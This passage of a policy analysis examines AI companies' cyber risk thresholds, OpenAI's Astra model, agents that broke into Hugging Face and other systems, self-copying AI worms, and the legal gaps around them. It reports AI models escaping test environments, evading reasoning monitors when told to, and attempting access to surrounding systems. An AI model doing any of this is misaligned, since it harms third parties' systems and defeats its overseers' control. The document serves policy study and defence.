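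Meta defines its thresholds by the outcome of an attack, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, a February 2026 comparison by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Several companies' thresholds mention zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. "Hardened" targets are ones that somebody has taken care to secure.

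| Company and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks for them without human help; or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
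| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network that follows best security practice, automatically and from start to finish |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
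| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |

Anthropic is missing from the table because its main framework no longer has a cyber threshold. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It doesn't mention malware or worms. The Frontier Model Forum quotes older Anthropic wording that listed "developing complex malware" among the abilities of concern, but Anthropic rewrote the policy later in February.

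Anthropic now assesses cyber risk under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's SB 53. According to Anthropic, that framework sorts models into tiers for cyber offence and covers sabotage and loss of control. As a result, the company's latest report under its main policy has no chapter on cyberattacks, although cyberattacks account for more of its changes than any other subject, as a security blogger points out in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The immediate cause of those changes was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed, engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity".

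The Frontier Model Forum finds that companies' cyber thresholds mostly depend on whether a model could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or could carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step, and several specify well-protected targets. The Forum accepts that words such as "significant" leave a lot to each developer's judgement, which makes companies' decisions hard to compare.

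### Why the bar is so high

OpenAI tracks only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be something that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021. These limits make sense for a framework that can stop a product launch, because if any help with any attack were enough, every useful programming model would cross the threshold.

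OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes disasters of a kind that has already happened. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies study the Morris worm and NotPetya when they imagine how bad an attack could be. NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017 without the help of AI, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. That is at most a twentieth of the damage OpenAI's definition requires.

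OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. It sets a much lower figure, counting a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, so NotPetya would easily qualify. But OpenAI measures almost the same abilities in both documents. The highest of the framework's three cyber tiers repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, and the middle tier is close to High. The lowest tier covers models that provide no more than public sources do, or that give technical help with known methods of attack.

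The frameworks' emphasis on hardened targets is harder to justify. WannaCry and the Toronto worm both relied on known weaknesses. A model that can't break into well-protected machines can still be very useful for attacking badly protected ones, which hospitals and small companies often have.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

The frameworks work best when the danger comes from a company's newest model. For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

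On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days that were not among the 20. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks.

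This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days without help. Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, but OpenAI was right not to wait until it had tested more.

OpenAI slowed its work in response to these results and to its models' intrusion at Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within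 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring increases the computing required for the monitored activity by roughly 20 per cent.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may block other customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

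It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The 2025 text requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still only planning the update. It can argue that the duty to halt never applied, because it built the safeguards before it made the formal finding. But it restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before the finding, and the framework contains no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check the safeguards. OpenAI took the risk seriously and accepted delays, but it decided for itself when the threshold applied and which safeguards were sufficient.

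OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses a weakness in the safeguards. The monitoring system reads a model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But Astra also seems less likely to misbehave. In tests that imitated the conditions before the Hugging Face intrusion, with safeguards off, Sol tried to get into the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never tried.

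OpenAI had rated Sol, one of the models involved in that intrusion, as High. The rating was reasonable, but it did not prevent the intrusion. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the intrusion. A company can therefore measure a model's ability correctly and still fail to prevent an intrusion if the model is running somewhere without those safeguards.

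### Self-replication and loss of control

A worm needs to copy itself as well as break into systems, and the companies treat self-copying differently from hacking. OpenAI lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category, meaning it studies the risk but has not set a threshold for it. The category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and obtain resources while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. It applies whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative, so it could in principle cover a criminal's worm.

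However, OpenAI excludes cases in which the model also relies on an ability that the company tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. The Toronto worm and the agents in the Palisade Research experiment spread by hacking, so OpenAI would assess them under its cybersecurity thresholds. They attacked undefended machines, which would not count as "reasonably hardened". A broader reading of the High threshold might still include the worm, because it automates the work of tailoring an attack to each victim, which has been a bottleneck for criminals. But it is strange to judge a self-spreading attack by how well its victims are protected rather than by how fast it spreads.

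OpenAI said in 2025 that its understanding of how self-replication could cause harm was not yet mature enough for a tracked category. The 2026 experiments weaken that reason considerably because they measured how often models break into a machine and set up a copy of themselves there.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run further tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer automatically have to apply them. It had concluded that the level of ability it originally had in mind did not require those safeguards. None of the four thresholds in the current policy is about replication. The closest, on misaligned AI, covers systems that could sabotage an organisation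 that relies on them, such as the AI company itself.

Google has a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control" by getting around basic oversight. This level would be relevant to agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but hardly to a worm that follows its author's instructions.

OpenAI's legal framework defines loss of control more fully, as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That would describe the Toronto worm quite well once it was running on captured machines. But the framework applies only to models that count as frontier models in California or as systemic risks in the EU, and the worm does not need such a model.

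### Malware built on somebody else's model

Each company tests only its own models, but developers of LLM-driven malware can use any model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published safety frameworks before the 2026 updates, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai are not among them. CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that has commercial models vote on its next action, was designed to use Gemini and models from three of those four companies. LAMEHUG used an Alibaba model, as did the longest chain of self-copying in the Palisade Research experiment.

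More frameworks would not necessarily have made a difference. If Alibaba had tested its Qwen model against OpenAI's thresholds, the model would almost certainly have come out below High, since writing the simple Windows commands that LAMEHUG needed takes little skill. Considering who the attackers were would not have changed the result either. The Frontier Model Forum says that frameworks generally focus on help for unskilled attackers and do not discuss thresholds for well-resourced professional groups. APT28, the Russian state group suspected of using LAMEHUG, is such a group and could have written the commands itself, so by the usual measure the model gave it almost no help.

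The same measure works poorly for cheap attacks. Ransomware like PromptLock costs so little to run that criminals might find it worthwhile to extort people who have little money. A skilled criminal could already have carried out each attack by hand, and each would do limited damage, so the harm would come from the number of victims. The Frontier Model Forum calls it an open question how to weigh help spread across many attackers against help that lets one attacker do something enormous.

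Under their frameworks, the companies consider other companies' models mostly as a reason to loosen their own requirements. Google may accept a release partly because similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already public, so its own adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires board approval for any risk report that relies heavily on this kind of argument.

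The argument is sound for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if criminals can download an equally good one. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer gradually sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic gives this as a reason for industry-wide rules.

### Small models and the harness

A small model that performs poorly in tests may do much better with the right harness. OpenAI tests its models with the best harnesses available and treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because somebody may later find a way to improve its performance. Google tries to estimate what people will build around a model, and may also reassess models that are not among the most capable.

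OpenAI's framework requires tests that match the access attackers will have, including further training if the company plans to publish a model's parameters. OpenAI applied this to gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It first tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in its normal form and found it below High. It then trained the model as a well-funded attacker might, which it called malicious fine-tuning. This meant training the model not to refuse and training it further on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text.

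Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below High. OpenAI decided it could safely publish both gpt-oss models. The test was unusually demanding because most attackers have neither OpenAI's expertise nor its computing power.

About three weeks later, ESET announced the discovery of PromptLock, whose samples used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. OpenAI's evaluation was correct by the framework's standard, but that standard had little to do with whether the model could run ransomware. PromptLock started on machines that were already infected and only needed a model that could sort files and write short scripts, which is far easier than automating an attack on a hardened network.

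OpenAI concentrated on the larger model because it was more capable. In New York University's tests, however, the smaller model was often more useful to an attacker because it refused less. An evaluation of maximum ability does not measure this difference in refusals, although an attacker who can retrain the larger model can remove it.

As recently as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no real-world case of a general-purpose AI system running a whole attack. It was reasonable to think that a model small enough to run on one graphics processor could not do so either.

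The Toronto worm ran on such a model and took control of most of the machines in its test network. Its harness made up for some of the model's weaknesses, for example by steering it away from attacks that had already failed. The model had to fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it was probably not much larger than gpt-oss-120b.

The worm shows that falling below OpenAI's High threshold is a poor guide to whether a model can drive a worm. It does not prove that small models reach that threshold, because its targets were undefended. OpenAI retrained its model to be better at hacking, while the Toronto researchers left theirs unchanged and improved the software around it, and a serious attacker could do both.

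Timing is also a problem because a company normally tests a model once, shortly before release, while people continue to write better harnesses for years. The Toronto harness also looks up newly published flaws, so the worm can attack software in ways nobody knew about when the developer tested the model. OpenAI promises to reassess its evaluations as techniques improve, and it can respond by adding safeguards or restricting access when a model runs on its own servers. It can't do this for copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

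### What the companies do about malware

Malware features much more prominently in the companies' rules for customers than in their risk frameworks. SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model are meant to block requests related to ransomware and to developing or delivering malware. Smaller AI systems called classifiers enforce these limits by checking for dangerous requests. Anthropic divides cyber activity into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and harmless uses. It blocks the first two even when the user isn't planning a catastrophe, although the high-risk group includes work that defenders also do.

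The companies also look for customers who get past the safeguards. These investigations led to Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts, Google's action against the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX and the report on the 2025 espionage campaign. They probably do more against ordinary malware than any capability threshold, because investigators can see what people are trying to build. Outsiders also get much of what they know about criminals' use of commercial models from these investigations, although each company decides which cases to publish and how much to reveal about its own failures.

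OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and investigates suspicious accounts. It makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from customers it considers high-risk.

All of this depends on the company running the model itself. Anthropic could ban the spies who used Claude Code, but OpenAI would not know if somebody ran PromptLock with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss. The companies' threat reports therefore mostly cover attackers who use commercial models, and the number of banned accounts could fall just because criminals had switched to open-weight ones.

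When researchers publish a much better harness, developers of open-weight models could use it to test the models they have already released and warn defenders about what those models can now do. They could not recall downloaded copies, but the results would help them decide whether to publish the next model.

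## The argument that the likeliest early threats escape AI safety rules

Reporting laws, company frameworks and the EU AI Act all work better on a leading company's own models than on malware built around a small downloadable one. Someone who finds this worrying could argue for wider definitions in four steps:

1. The first autonomous systems to do serious harm will probably be malware that people deploy on freely available models.
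2. AI safety regimes leave such malware out.
3. No other law does the job.
4. Wider definitions would reduce the harm.

The argument gets weaker as it goes on. The prediction about malware is plausible, and most of that malware does fall outside AI safety rules. But other laws cover more of it than the argument implies, and wider definitions would change very little.

### Which threat is likely to come first

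Criminals and spies already use malware that spreads by itself, so they need no new motive to try an AI worm. Air and colleagues suggest they might want one to gather intelligence, evade sanctions or keep their access to a network while its defenders respond. Trying one would also be cheap. A GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself from Canada to India, costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. That chain of copies took less than three hours, so an attacker who rented the first machine and stole the others would have paid between about $3 and $5.

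For now, it is easier for a criminal to use a model deliberately than for a model to escape on its own initiative. An escaping model would have to get its parameters out of its developer's systems and find hardware powerful enough to run them, whereas a criminal can download an open-weight model. Air and colleagues expect these obstacles to shrink.

Past attacks also support this argument. In AI-enabled hacking before July 2026, attackers told the AI to break in and people took some part in the operation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an AI model that had guided attackers to a water utility's control network, in an attack that included more than 2,800 attempted logins (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

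One reason for doubt is that ordinary malware still works. A ransomware gang that already gets into badly defended hospitals gains little by adding a model that often writes faulty code, which may be why LLM-driven malware is still rare. A worm that carries its own model also needs to find GPUs, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers on the public internet have suitable ones.

The most striking intrusions of 2026 also came from the leading developers' own models. In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, gives this as a reason to regulate "advanced closed-weight models" urgently. By October, the programmer mortoray (2026) could list break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in *Why aren’t AI companies being charged for hacking?*, including one at an Australian government health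 website. The prediction would already be wrong if it were about the first autonomous intrusions.

But the argument is about serious harm, and the intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited damage. A developer has good reason to stop such an accident once it discovers it, whereas criminals can make money by repeating an attack. The public record also overrepresents accidents, because the companies have disclosed theirs and criminals do not publish their attacks.

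A third possibility is that criminals do the first serious damage with a leading commercial model. The attackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign chose Claude, presumably because it was better than anything they could download. Until a provider shuts them out, attackers have less reason to accept a weaker model. Malware that runs on free models is still a reasonable guess about where serious harm will start, but the evidence is too thin to base policy on that guess alone.

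### Why AI safety rules miss it

AI safety rules can miss malware for three reasons, which need different remedies:

| Reason | Example | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The definition excludes it | AI-written malware that calls no model is not an "AI system" under the EU AI Act | A wider definition |
| The definition includes it, but no duty follows | The Toronto worm is an AI system, but not a high-risk one | A new duty |
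| The duty falls on someone who will not comply | A criminal would have to mark a ransom note as AI-generated | A duty on somebody else |

Closing one of these gaps often exposes another. If the EU classified all AI-written code as an AI system, ransomware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help would have the same legal status as PromptLock, and that status carries almost no duties. If legislators then added strict duties, they would fall on the ransomware's author, who is already ignoring criminal law.

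Compute thresholds are a partial exception. If California lowered the amount of training compute at which a model counts as a "frontier model", the new duties would fall on companies that regulators can identify and hold responsible. Those companies could test a model before publishing it, but they still could not report what other people did with downloaded copies.

The claim that AI safety regimes exclude malware is also too broad. Public incident databases readily accept malware incidents, although they impose no obligations. The EU's reporting duty can apply to ransomware that uses a leading commercial model, if the model's developer learns of the attack. The claim is most accurate for a worm that runs on a small open-weight model, where the main difficulty is that nobody who could comply with a duty has any control over the worm.

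### What computer-crime law already covers

Computer-crime laws apply whether or not a program contains AI. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires its more than 75 member countries to punish people who intentionally enter computers without the right to do so, damage data or disrupt systems. It also covers making or supplying programs designed mainly for these crimes. EU Directive 2013/40 contains similar offences and requires a maximum sentence of at least five years in prison for attacks that cause serious damage or hit critical infrastructure.

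The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lists the offences in more detail. They include extorting money by threatening to damage a computer, and knowingly sending out a program in order to cause damage. A first conviction for this second offence can bring up to ten years in prison if the program damages ten or more computers within a year or causes losses of at least $5,000. If the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death, the maximum is life.

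Someone who used a program like PromptLock against a hospital would therefore commit the same crimes as any other ransomware operator, even if a model had selected the files. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

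These laws are hard to enforce against anonymous criminals and foreign spies. Russia has never joined the Budapest Convention, and it will not extradite members of APT28, its military's hackers. But a European AI regulator would have no better chance of reaching them. Weak enforcement is a reason to improve policing and international cooperation, not to add a second set of rules that the same people would ignore.

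The laws also do little about companies whose models attackers misuse. Both the Convention and the Directive require the supplier to intend that somebody will use the program for a crime. They would cover a seller of WormGPT, one of the models that Csernatoni and Pawlak describe as made for criminals, but not Alibaba, which publishes Qwen for general use. Treating a developer as an accomplice is just as difficult because, according to the online law and policy journal Just Security, it generally requires a specific intent to further the crime, which is hard to prove when a product has so many lawful uses.

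### An intrusion nobody intended

The case at Hugging Face gives computer-crime law the most trouble. Every CFAA offence that might fit requires someone to have knowingly or intentionally entered a computer or sent out a harmful program. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* concludes that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone". The intent has to belong to a defendant, which a model cannot be without some form of legal personhood, and nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to attack Hugging Face.

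*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its models until it was over.

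Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". His comparison shows how odd the result is, and also why it happens. A US company can be criminally liable for what its employees do in their work, but no court has extended this rule to software.

People have looked for the missing intent in three places. Cohen and colleagues look to recklessness, suggesting that a company might break the law if it turns off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. The CFAA does have an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it applies only to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness about the access is not enough. The precedents they cite don't solve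 this problem, because the access was intentional in both. A carmaker's remote software update had unintended effects, but the company had meant to send it to those cars, and Robert Morris had meant his worm to enter other people's machines.

mortoray goes further, arguing that the break-ins were a foreseeable result of how the companies built their systems and that this amounts to intent. He adds that intent carries over if someone tries to hack one system and ends up in another. That may be right when both break-ins are illegal, but OpenAI had permission to attack the targets in its own test, so it had no criminal intent to carry over. Being able to foresee a result is also usually evidence of carelessness, not intent.

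Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, gave Johnson a better argument, that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know its models might behave this way. The argument depends on when a company learned of the danger. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems from April, but the company found out only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Kajunju's argument is therefore stronger for future incidents than for most of those already on the list, and a prosecutor would still have to show that knowing a model might break in somewhere is the same as intending it to.

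European law might give a slightly different answer. The Budapest Convention lets each country decide what "intentionally" means. German courts, for example, generally treat someone who foresees a result and accepts it as having intended it, but not someone who seriously trusts that it won't happen. OpenAI had tried to isolate its test, which suggests it wrongly trusted that nothing would escape. A company that repeated such a test after several escapes, without fixing the cause, could much less plausibly claim that trust.

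Civil law does not require intent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's argument that victims could use state tort law and that the Federal Trade Commission could treat such incidents as unfair business practices. In Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but not for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a victim alleging carelessness would do better under state law.

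Computer-crime law thus covers criminals who deploy malware on purpose, whatever model the malware uses, but is hard to apply to a respectable company whose agent breaks into a system by accident. This gap is nearly the opposite of the one that the argument for wider definitions depends on.

### A worm whose author has lost control

Losing control of a worm is no defence for someone who released it on purpose, as the Morris case showed. The CFAA now has separate offences for damage that an intruder intended, caused recklessly or simply caused. If someone wanted only to steal passwords, but released a worm that planned its own attacks and wiped a hospital's records, a prosecutor would have to prove only that they meant the worm to break in, not that they wanted the records wiped.

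The result changes if a worm escapes from a laboratory. If the Toronto worm had escaped its test network, its designers would have been in much the same position as OpenAI, with no intent to enter a stranger's computer. This result is uncomfortable because the victims could suffer the same damage as from a criminal's worm.

Convicting the worm's author would not remove the worm from infected machines, and the author may have no way to stop it. Air and colleagues warn that there would be "no single off switch". Each owner would have to clean their own machines, so a public authority could help most by detecting the worm early and telling everyone how to block it.

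### What victims and manufacturers must report

Cybersecurity law already provides some of this early warning, and it depends much less on intent. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, a victim must report an event that disrupts a service or harms people severely enough. The victim must say in its 24-hour warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, but it must report either way. Within a month of the 72-hour notification, it must also file a fuller report that describes the type of threat or the root cause.

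The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also imposes a reporting duty on companies that make software and connected devices. From 11 September 2026, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. The Act's definition of such a flaw refers to a "malicious actor", which again raises the question of intent. According to Cohen and colleagues, OpenAI's models got onto the open internet through a flaw in another company's proxy software. If this happened today, the software's maker could argue that it had no duty to report the flaw because no malicious actor was involved. Keeping quiet for that reason would be perverse, because criminals could use the same flaw.

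The table shows how these laws would probably apply to an agent's accidental break-in and to a worm that somebody released deliberately.

| Law | Break-in nobody intended | Worm its author can no longer control |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention and Directive 2013/40 | Probably no crime, unless national law counts accepting a known risk as intent | A crime |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Probably no crime | A crime |
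| NIS2 | The victim reports it, if the law covers the victim and the incident is significant | The same |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Unclear, because of the words "malicious actor" | The manufacturer reports any flaw in its product that the worm exploits |

Whether "no other law does the job" is true depends on what the law is meant to do. Existing law provides for punishing people who deploy malware, though it often fails in practice for reasons unrelated to AI. It also requires many victims to report attacks to the authorities, but the reports need not mention AI and do not go to the officials who oversee AI models. If the aim is to recall a worm that is already running on hijacked computers, no law can do that.

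### Comparing the remedies

Legislators could widen the definitions or make other changes. The following table compares four options, using the Toronto worm and the Hugging Face intrusion as test cases.

| Remedy | Criminal's worm on an open-weight model | Developer's agent that escapes a test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite "AI system" | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Paperwork for makers of ordinary software |
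| Add AI questions to cyber incident reports | Helps officials notice it | Helps officials notice it | Victims' time, and many answers of "unknown" |
| Put duties on those who release or host models | Some effect before release, little afterwards | Strong effect | Fewer open models, more checks on customers |
| Monitor agents in use | Protects agents that a worm might take over | Strong effect | Computing power and privacy |

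### Rewriting "AI system"

A definition broad enough to include all dangerous malware would also include many other things. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Mark Warner's office of a draft US bill, describes an agent as a system that perceives its environment, acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules", and makes decisions towards a goal with minimal human oversight. WannaCry met this description in 2017, when it looked for other machines, followed its author's rules and spread without supervision, and a thermostat arguably meets it too.

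Warner's draft is about competition and consumer choice, where a wide definition may do little harm. In a safety law with demanding duties, the same definition would cover companies that make backup programs, factory controls and antivirus software, without changing what malware writers do. It would also make the law worse at identifying what is new, because a category that includes both the Toronto worm and WannaCry would not help a regulator count the attacks that a language model had planned.

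Some narrower changes of wording would be worthwhile. The EU could make clear that a program and the remote model it calls are one AI system, and that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests that reach other people's computers. The second change would have settled part of the dispute about OpenAI's duty to report, but neither would do anything about criminals.

### Recording the AI's part in an attack

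Cyber incident reports already go to the right people for dealing with malware, so the simplest improvement is to ask victims about AI in the reports they have to write anyway. Four questions would cover most of what the public databases fail to record:

- Did the software call a model while it was running?
- Which model was it, and whose computer ran it?
- Did the model choose the target, the method or the next step?
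- Could a person have intervened?

Csernatoni and Pawlak similarly propose European reporting procedures for significant incidents that involve AI, shared channels for reports of strange behaviour by agents, and common standards for classifying failures. National incident-response teams would work together under ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They argue that without these measures, officials will struggle to tell an isolated malfunction from the start of a wider campaign.

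The questions would add little work if they came in the final report. In the first 24 hours, a hospital's technicians should be restoring its systems, not working out which model wrote a command. Many victims would never find out, especially when the model ran elsewhere, so the form would need an "unknown" option, and nobody should read a blank answer as proof that no AI was involved. The reports would still leave out small organisations that the directive does not cover.

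These reports would help defenders recognise a worm that behaves differently on every machine, though they would not stop it by themselves. Over time, they would also show whether malware that runs on free models is the most likely source of serious harm. For both reasons, it makes sense to start with the reports before choosing anything more expensive.

Developers have better evidence than victims do, if they keep it. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to report certain incidents to the US Department of Homeland Security and to preserve records, including the model's parameters, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI has since decommissioned the unreleased model involved in the July intrusion and restricted researchers' access to it, Alston & Bird reports. A duty to preserve such a model would let investigators test their explanations later, although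 someone could steal the stored copy of a dangerous model.

### Duties on those who release or host models

Developers of open-weight models have the most influence before publication. A law could require them to test each model with a good harness and further training in hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to hold back any model that could drive a worm. Someone would have to decide how much ability is too much. The Toronto worm ran on an unmodified model from 2025, so a limit low enough to stop it would probably also rule out many models that people now use for ordinary programming.

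More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, according to 葉. They say such models strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks open-weight models are more likely to do the opposite. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The companies are right that a defender can study an open model and run it without sending a victim's data to anyone else. But there is also support for Amodei's worry, since Mindgard, a British security firm, got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks.

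Duties on hosts would work well in some cases and hardly at all in others. A service that runs a model for its customers could have cut off LAMEHUG, but a website that only offers models for download has much less control. In the Palisade Research experiment, some agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, so a host might notice part of a worm's activity. But most of the successful agents copied the model directly from the first machine and needed no host.

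Companies that rent out GPUs could check who their customers are, which would make it harder to start a worm anonymously for a few dollars. The checks would also burden students and small research groups, and attackers could get around them by using stolen accounts or a company in another country.

The Kill Switch Act shows how a rule for large companies can go wrong when applied to open models. The bill would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. It targets companies with $500 million in revenue or models that use $100 million of computing power, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*. OpenAI could comply for GPT-6 Astra but not for copies of gpt-oss on other people's computers. Unless the law made an exception, it might stop OpenAI from publishing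 open-weight models, while a smaller developer could publish equally capable ones.

Letting officials shut models down also carries a political risk. The Next Web reports that critics fear the government could use this power as a weapon, because the Trump administration has been in conflict with Anthropic and the bill would give the power to Trump's Department of Homeland Security. Requiring companies to be able to stop their own agents carries less of this risk, and it would have been enough at Hugging Face if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion.

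### Making developers pay

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to be careful without a regulator having to specify every precaution. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. The bill would amend the CFAA. According to 葉, a developer could face criminal charges or a lawsuit if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

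This would fill the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. But "should have known" is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low standard for a crime that might send an executive to prison. Just before the bill appeared, Roll Call described Hawley's plans in terms of reckless design, which is a better test for criminal cases. Companies might also respond mainly with paperwork. Cohen and colleagues already advise them to document every decision about safeguards, because a written risk analysis can help defend against a charge of recklessness.

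The bill would do much less about a criminal's worm. If a criminal builds a harness around a Qwen model, the criminal is probably the developer of the resulting agent, and existing law already applies. If a court instead decided that Alibaba was the developer, publishing almost any good programming model could carry a risk of criminal liability, because such models can help with hacking and nobody can keep safeguards in place on a downloaded copy.

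Other proposals would leave criminal law unchanged. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims when one causes harm (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would help third parties bring lawsuits against the companies that develop AI (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). When an agent escapes, the victim is a third party such as Hugging Face. Ohm would go further and make developers strictly liable, so they would pay for the damage however careful they had been. A large company could treat this as a cost of doing business, but a small group that gives its models away might have to stop.

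### Monitoring agents in use

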